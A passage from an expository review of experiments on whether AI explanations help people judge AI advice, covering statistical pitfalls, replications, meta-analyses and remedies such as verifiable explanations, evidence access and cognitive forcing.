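Even this is too optimistic, because it treats the 100 judgements as if 100 different people had made them. Someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. To allow for this, multiply the margin by:

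√(1 + (judgements per person − 1) × correlation between one person's judgements)

With a correlation of 0.2, the margin grows from 14 points to about 17.5. If each participant accepted either all four answers or none, the correlation would be 1 and the margin would be 28 points, because a participant's judgements after the first would add no information.

The researchers would need about 190 people per group to reduce the margin to five points with no correlation, and more than 300 with a correlation of 0.2. Making a calculation like this before a study begins is part of a power analysis, which estimates how many people are needed to detect an effect of a given size. Peters and Carman found no power analysis in 111 of the 126 purely quantitative studies they audited.

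Researchers can deal with repeated answers by using a mixed-effects model. For the wrong answers in this example, it might look like this:

log-odds of accepting = baseline + effect of the explanation + this person's tendency + this question's tendency

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets the effects be added together. The last two terms account for people who accept almost everything and questions that mislead almost everyone. Without them, a difference caused by a few trusting people or one misleading question might look like an effect of the explanation.

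In Gaube's model, results varied more between X-rays than between doctors (variance 1.10 versus 0.60). The analysis included only six X-rays, because one showed a healthy patient with nothing to mark and another was missing its arrows after a technical fault. A different six might easily have given a different result, and adding more doctors would not have solved this.

Mixed-effects models are easy to misread when they contain an interaction, a term for how one variable changes the effect of another. In the low-stakes group in Johnson's experiment, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a right answer when the AI disagreed. Each extra standard deviation of time multiplied the odds of doing so by 3.09. For the high-stakes group, the interaction multiplies this figure by 0.32, which gives 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1, so time made almost no difference. The abstract describes participants as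 "increasingly deferring to incorrect AI advice as decision time increased", which these estimates don't support.

### No difference, or not enough evidence?

Researchers often mistake a difference that isn't significant for no difference, as in Shymanski and colleagues' chess experiment. An equivalence test, like the one the same team ran on its pension data, can show that any difference is too small to matter. The researchers first decide how small that is, say five points. They then check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction, usually by seeing whether the 90% confidence interval fits between −5 and +5. In the example with 25 people per group, the interval would run from about −12 to +12 even if both groups accepted the same number of wrong answers, so that experiment could never show equivalence to within five points.

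The opposite mistake is to run so many tests that at least one is likely to look significant by chance. Chen and colleagues compared tutors with online workers in 23 separate tests, covering accuracy, time, overreliance and underreliance. With 23 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95²³, or about 69%.

They found 11 significant differences, far more than the one or so expected by chance. But the tests overlap, because they involve the same people and some of the same answers. The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Only one difference meets this stricter threshold: with highlighted words, tutors rejected more of the AI's right verdicts than online workers did. Bonferroni is too strict for overlapping tests, so some of the others are probably real,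 but the 11 don't all deserve the same weight.

### Exclusions and preregistration

It is reasonable to exclude participants who weren't paying attention, but deciding whom to exclude after seeing the data can produce a false effect. Suppose two groups of 25 people each see 100 wrong AI answers, four per person, and accept 50 of them. The researchers notice that three people in one group accepted everything and drop them as careless. The remaining 22 accepted 38 of 88 wrong answers, or 43%, so their group's explanation seems to have reduced overreliance by seven points. The three people may have been careless, but they may also have been misled by the explanation.

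Senoner and colleagues decided in advance which factory workers to exclude, such as those who ran out of time or approved every product. This removed eight of 56 workers, and the results held when the researchers included those eight.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusion rules and planned analysis before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes why psychologists adopted it. In a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Preregistered studies since then have tended to report smaller effects and more null results. Some of this may be because careful researchers are more likely to preregister.

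A preregistered study can still contain unplanned analyses. Johnson preregistered the analysis of performance, but looked at the link between time and reliance after seeing that the high-stakes group had been slower and less careful. Preregistration lets readers see that the second analysis was unplanned and treat its result as a hypothesis. It doesn't make participants more like real users or guarantee the planned sample size. Gaube and colleagues preregistered their study but fell short of their planned 128 doctors in each group.

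### Do the results hold up?

Direct replications of explanation studies seem to be rare. The most informative attempt is a revised version of an experiment on online fraud. In the original, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus et al., 2021), three professional analysts decided whether to accept online payments that a model had flagged as suspicious. The analysts were much less accurate with the model's fraud score than without it, and adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy.

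In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) brought back the same three analysts but made the work more realistic. About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, instead of half as before, which matched the analysts' real work. Analysts could refer a difficult case to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions, so a large fraud counted for more than a small one.

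| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Details and fraud score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
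| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

This time the fraud score made analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions, yet analysts were more confident with LIME and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. Explanations that showed features irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp, led to about the same losses as real ones.

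The table also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss, though neither difference was significant. Someone who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed so much about the original study at once that we can't tell which change made the difference. They also tested the conditions in sequence, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last. They suspect that the analysts got better at ignoring explanations over time, which would make TreeSHAP look slow. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession. The original finding did not hold under more realistic conditions, but nobody has shown that it would fail under the original ones.

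Other results have held up better, although most of them concern opinions:

- Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had new participants rank three explanations for each of 40 fact-checking verdicts by how much of the important information they covered. The rankings were similar to the original ones.
- FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, a page in an online atlas of replications, records a 2025 repeat of a study on public trust in automated decisions. Explaining the decisions again raised trust, but a secondary result differed, so the atlas lists the outcome as mixed.
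- Cau and Spano analysed two of their experiments together, one on loans and one on screening job candidates. The AI's confidence was the strongest predictor in both.
- The reanalysis of Bansal's law school data by Guo and colleagues confirmed that explanations brought no significant improvement, though it couldn't check whether new participants would behave the same way.

Two studies of skin cancer diagnosis may have compatible results, even though only one found that explanations improved accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found no significant gain in accuracy when 116 clinicians saw explanations as well as the AI's predictions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. The 2024 result doesn't necessarily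 rule out a gain of less than three points.

### Checks before using a result

A designer who wants to apply a study's result to a real system should ask:

1. Did the participants know as much about the job, and about AI, as the system's users will? If the paper claims that expertise matters, look for a test of the difference between the groups' gains, not a separate result for each group.
2. What did a mistake cost the participants, and did they know which mistakes were worst?
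3. Did a real method produce the explanations, including those for wrong answers?
4. How many wrong answers did each group judge? Dividing 140 by the square root of that number gives the approximate margin, in percentage points, on a difference between two equal groups. It will be wider if each person judged several answers.
5. If the paper reports no difference, is its confidence interval narrow enough to rule out a difference that would matter to users?
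6. Do the main result and the exclusions match the preregistration, if there is one?
7. Has anyone found the same thing with different people and different cases? If not, try the explanation on some of the system's own users first, with past cases whose outcomes are known, and give a second group the same advice without it.

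## When explanations do improve decisions

Most of the explanations in these experiments did little to help people check the AI's answers. A list of feature scores can't establish whether a borrower will repay, nor can a heatmap establish whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia. A defender of explanations can therefore argue that the failures come from particular designs and tasks, and that an explanation helps when it suits the task.

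If that is right, the average effect should be small, but individual results should vary a lot. Researchers should also be able to predict where explanations will help.

### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To compare results across tasks, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores typically vary. If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of 1.5 points.

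*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found only nine suitable papers, with 11 comparisons between AI advice with and without an explanation. On average, explanations raised accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The effect in a new experiment could plausibly fall between −0.59 and 0.74. If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, that range runs from a loss of nine points to a gain of 11. The analysis also counted confidence scores as explanations, which makes the result slightly harder to interpret.

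*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 27 papers and 7,706 participants for the same comparison. The average effect was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), a little over one percentage point on the scale above. Advice with an explanation beat no help by 0.52, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

The true effect may be even smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or excluding participants after the fact. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk. In those with the lowest risk it was 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. The effects of feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly.

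About half of the variation between Haag's 68 results was more than chance would produce, which fits the view that design makes a large difference. But that share fell to 15% when Haag removed the five most unusual results, which weakens that view. The low figure may partly reflect how similar most of the experiments were, since Haag covered only classification tasks and those three families of explanation. Removing extreme results also makes the rest look more alike, and the five may include designs that worked.

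In the largest analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did worse on average (Hedges' g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on explanations.

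That advice goes too far. The analysis compares experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, which differ in many other ways. The results also varied enormously, with 97.7% of the variation beyond what chance would produce. They depended partly on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

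Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that most participants had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included groups that received feedback.

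When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.30. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. People may need to see an explanation next to the right answer many times before they learn which explanations to believe.

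Giving people feedback on their decisions is promising, but nobody has properly tested whether it makes explanations more useful. The figure of 0.30 comes from 24 results in at most ten papers, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another. Bansal's participants also found out after every review whether they had been right, and explanations didn't make them more accurate overall. Feedback may also be hard to arrange in practice. A loan officer waits years to learn whether an approved applicant repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

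Individual experiments sometimes find a clear benefit. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that lay people's answers about radiology reports were more likely to match the experts' when an explanation was present, although the analysis scored the majority vote rather than each person's decision.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance comes from how people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously.

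They think earlier experiments found no benefit because researchers chose tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much work as finding the answer. Reading an argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as reading the question. Estimating the fat on a plate from a list of ingredients is no easier than estimating it from a photograph.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments by asking a total of 731 people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. A maze is a good way to test the theory because its difficulty is easy to adjust and following a highlighted path is much quicker than searching for one.

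- In the first experiment, explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes. On harder ones, people who saw an explanation over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer.
- In the second and third, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow.
- In the fourth, with 114 people, overreliance fell when a correct answer paid more.
- In the fifth, 76 people made choices that revealed how much money an explanation was worth to them. They put a higher value on explanations that were easy to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

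In Johnson's experiment on cartoon bone disease, people with more at stake relied on wrong advice more, which seems to conflict with the fourth result. But Johnson's AI gave no explanations. A larger reward can only make checking worthwhile if people have some way to check, and those participants could do little except look at the picture again.

### When the explanation settles the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, because anyone can see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall.

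The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The praise is there, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review.

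Fok and Weld describe two ways in which explanations that can't show whether the AI's answer is correct mislead people. The AI may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review, or a bad reason for a correct one, which leads a careful user to reject the answer. Someone who avoids both mistakes still has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They attribute no such gain to explanations in the other 24. However, they made these judgements when the results were already known, which makes such a neat pattern easier to find.

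They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. If the encyclopedia does say that Einstein was born in Ulm, it doesn't matter whether the AI used that sentence to find its answer. This strengthens the case that showing people more than an answer can help them, but the sentence helps as evidence about Einstein and may explain nothing about the AI.

It also limits how much explanations can help in lending. An explanation could quote the line of a bank statement that shows a missed payment, and the loan officer could check it. But no explanation lets the officer verify that an applicant will default, because of two people with identical applications, one may default and the other may repay.

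### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts overlap, since Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree and that its cost matters. Neither paper gives the following formula, but it helps to show where they part:

value of checking = chance the AI is wrong × chance the check reveals it × gain from correcting it

People should check an AI's answer when the expected gain from checking is greater than the value of the time it takes. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, correcting a mistake earns 50p, and a check always reveals the mistake. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 1 × 50p = 10p. Someone who values their time at 15p a minute will skip a check that takes a minute, but will make one that takes 20 seconds and so costs 5p. If the check reveals only one mistake in ten, it is worth 1p, so they will skip the 20-second check too.

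Vasconcelos and colleagues focus mainly on the cost and the gain, and Fok and Weld mainly on the middle term, so their predictions differ in two situations.

In one experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the explanation the same but varied the reward for accuracy. They predicted that people would overrely on the AI less when accuracy paid more, and the results confirmed this. If only the explanation's verifiability mattered, there would be no reason to expect a difference.

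A designer can make an explanation easier to read without making it more conclusive, for example by tidying up a chart of feature scores. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that overreliance falls as explanations get easier to understand. Fok and Weld would expect little or no improvement from such a change, and the evidence here tends to support them. Bansal's highlighted words were easy to read but didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes on beer reviews. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people drew the most unsupported conclusions from the two explanations they otherwise understood best.

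Fok and Weld suggest another test, in which an AI must say which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path from the start. If the AI draws a path to its chosen exit, people can see that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation won't help, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. They haven't run the experiment, and even with all three paths drawn, users would have to trust that each is the shortest path to its exit.

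Under this formula, checking is worth less the more accurate the AI is. If the AI in the example were wrong one time in 50, even a perfect check would be worth only 1p. People would sensibly stop checking unless the explanation made it almost effortless or a mistake cost far more than 50p.

### Making people decide first

Several remedies, which researchers call cognitive forcing, are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. The system may make users wait for its advice, or ask them for their own answer first.

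According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. That looks more like a general fall in acceptance than better judgement, though it may still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that let its users choose would probably end up removing the measures.

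People can also find it hard to give up an answer they gave in advance. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report this from two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and each team drafted two AI agents per game. On some questions, the players agreed on their own answer before seeing both agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They then chose a final answer.

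The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, slightly better than always picking the better of their two agents' answers (77.6%). They rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other agent was right, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Every team answered before seeing the agents' answers, so the tournament can't show whether seeing them straight away would have helped or hurt.

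### Putting the evidence on the screen

If people need to verify answers, showing them the evidence should help. Kim and colleagues found that links to sources made people less likely to follow wrong answers, although participants clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. They made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents about each claim one click away on the same screen. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The AI was right half the time.

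All three groups could open the documents. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty.

| Explanation | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People in every group distinguished right predictions from wrong ones well, with a gap of 37 to 39 points between the two rates. Explanations did not significantly affect this, but people who had them opened fewer documents.

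Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully. Every group had evidence, so the experiment doesn't test this directly, but the results from the group without explanations are a strong hint that it is true. Those participants saw only a verdict, a certainty score and the documents. The score couldn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones, because the researchers had made it high equally often for both. The 37-point gap must therefore have come from the documents or from what participants already knew, and they reported using the documents far more often than their own knowledge.

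The main drawback is time. The whole session took half an hour on average. In an early trial without a time limit, participants only had to decide whether each claim was true, and they became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI. Users who read all the evidence may need the AI only to find it. The researchers changed the task to draw participants' attention back to the AI.

The documents can also persuade people for bad reasons. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics.

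### Explanations that cite the question

Pointing to the relevant evidence might save some of that time, and the tournament offers some support for this. Gor and colleagues report that teams abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. On one question, one agent agreed with the players and reported 95% confidence. The other disagreed and reported only 80%, but it cited the wording of the question. The players trusted the citation, switched answers, and were right.

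This finding was observational. The agents wrote their own explanations, so those that cited clues may have been better agents or had easier questions. Explanations also played a small part overall. An observer who coded the teams' discussions found that teams cited an explanation as a reason for 4.4% of their revised answers, and agreement between the agents for 54.8%.

Gor and colleagues also examined which features of an explanation predicted a correct answer and which predicted that players would choose it. Grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both, so it probably helped players tell right answers from wrong ones. But players were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, and these surface features were not among the best predictors of a correct answer. If developers trained agents to quote more, players might trust the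 quotations even when they didn't support the answer.

### Ranges instead of single values

An ordinary counterfactual gives one alternative, such as a loan of £14,000 instead of £20,000. An interval counterfactual gives a range: "For any loan between £10,000 and £14,000, the system would have recommended approval." The range gives more information about how the model behaves near the case being explained.

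In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some saw no explanation, while others saw feature scores, single counterfactuals or intervals. Only the people who saw intervals made significantly better estimates than those who saw no explanation, and they took no longer to complete the experiment.

The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the results do not clearly show that intervals are superior, although Röber and colleagues write that they do. People with intervals were also no better at predicting what the AI would estimate for a new house, a task on which people who understood the model better should have done better.

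In a later part of the study, participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own. Those shown intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of each house's ten features. Relying more on the AI was a good policy, because its estimates were generally closer to the true price than people's own. But Röber and colleagues don't report whether people chose the AI more often when it was accurate than when it was badly wrong, so the result is evidence that people accepted the AI more, but not that they became more discerning.

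### Reasoning rewritten for the reader

Another remedy is to reorganise a reasoning trace so that people can check it one step at a time. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a language model divide its solutions to school maths problems into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, assumptions and result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on, and could correct a mistake and have the model continue from there.

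On either account, this ought to work. Arithmetic is easy to verify, and the format was meant to save effort. Eighty people each checked two right solutions and two wrong ones, either in the new format or as ordinary step-by-step reasoning:

| | New format | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
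| People who spotted at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |

The ratings rose significantly, but there is no sign that the new format helped people separate right solutions from wrong ones. The difference in solutions judged correctly could easily be chance. Schröppel doesn't test the difference in the last row, but by a rough calculation it falls just short of significance, and it is in the wrong direction.

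The most likely cause is length. The new format made the model's output about three times as long, partly because each step repeated information that ordinary reasoning leaves unstated. Each step may have been easier to check, but people had much more to read.

### Warnings about what an explanation does not show

The simplest remedy is to tell people what they shouldn't conclude from an explanation. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) propose warning labels like those on hazardous products. They study explanations of the data used to train a system, where a label might state that the information helps users judge how well the data covers different groups but can't show whether a particular prediction is right.

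Anik and Bunt haven't tested the labels, so nobody knows whether they would improve judgement or just make people warier of every answer. In one of their studies, 32 participants preferred longer explanations of training data, even though these took more mental effort. The longer explanations also increased trust and the feeling of understanding, a feeling that labels would have to counteract.

Experiments with similar warnings have had mixed results. Lakkaraju and Bastani told law students that the explanations they saw of a bail model showed only correlations, but most of those whose explanation left out race and gender still trusted the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' message about the apartment with too many bathrooms worked better, perhaps because it told people exactly what was odd about the case. But a designer can write such a specific warning only for a problem that somebody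 has already noticed.
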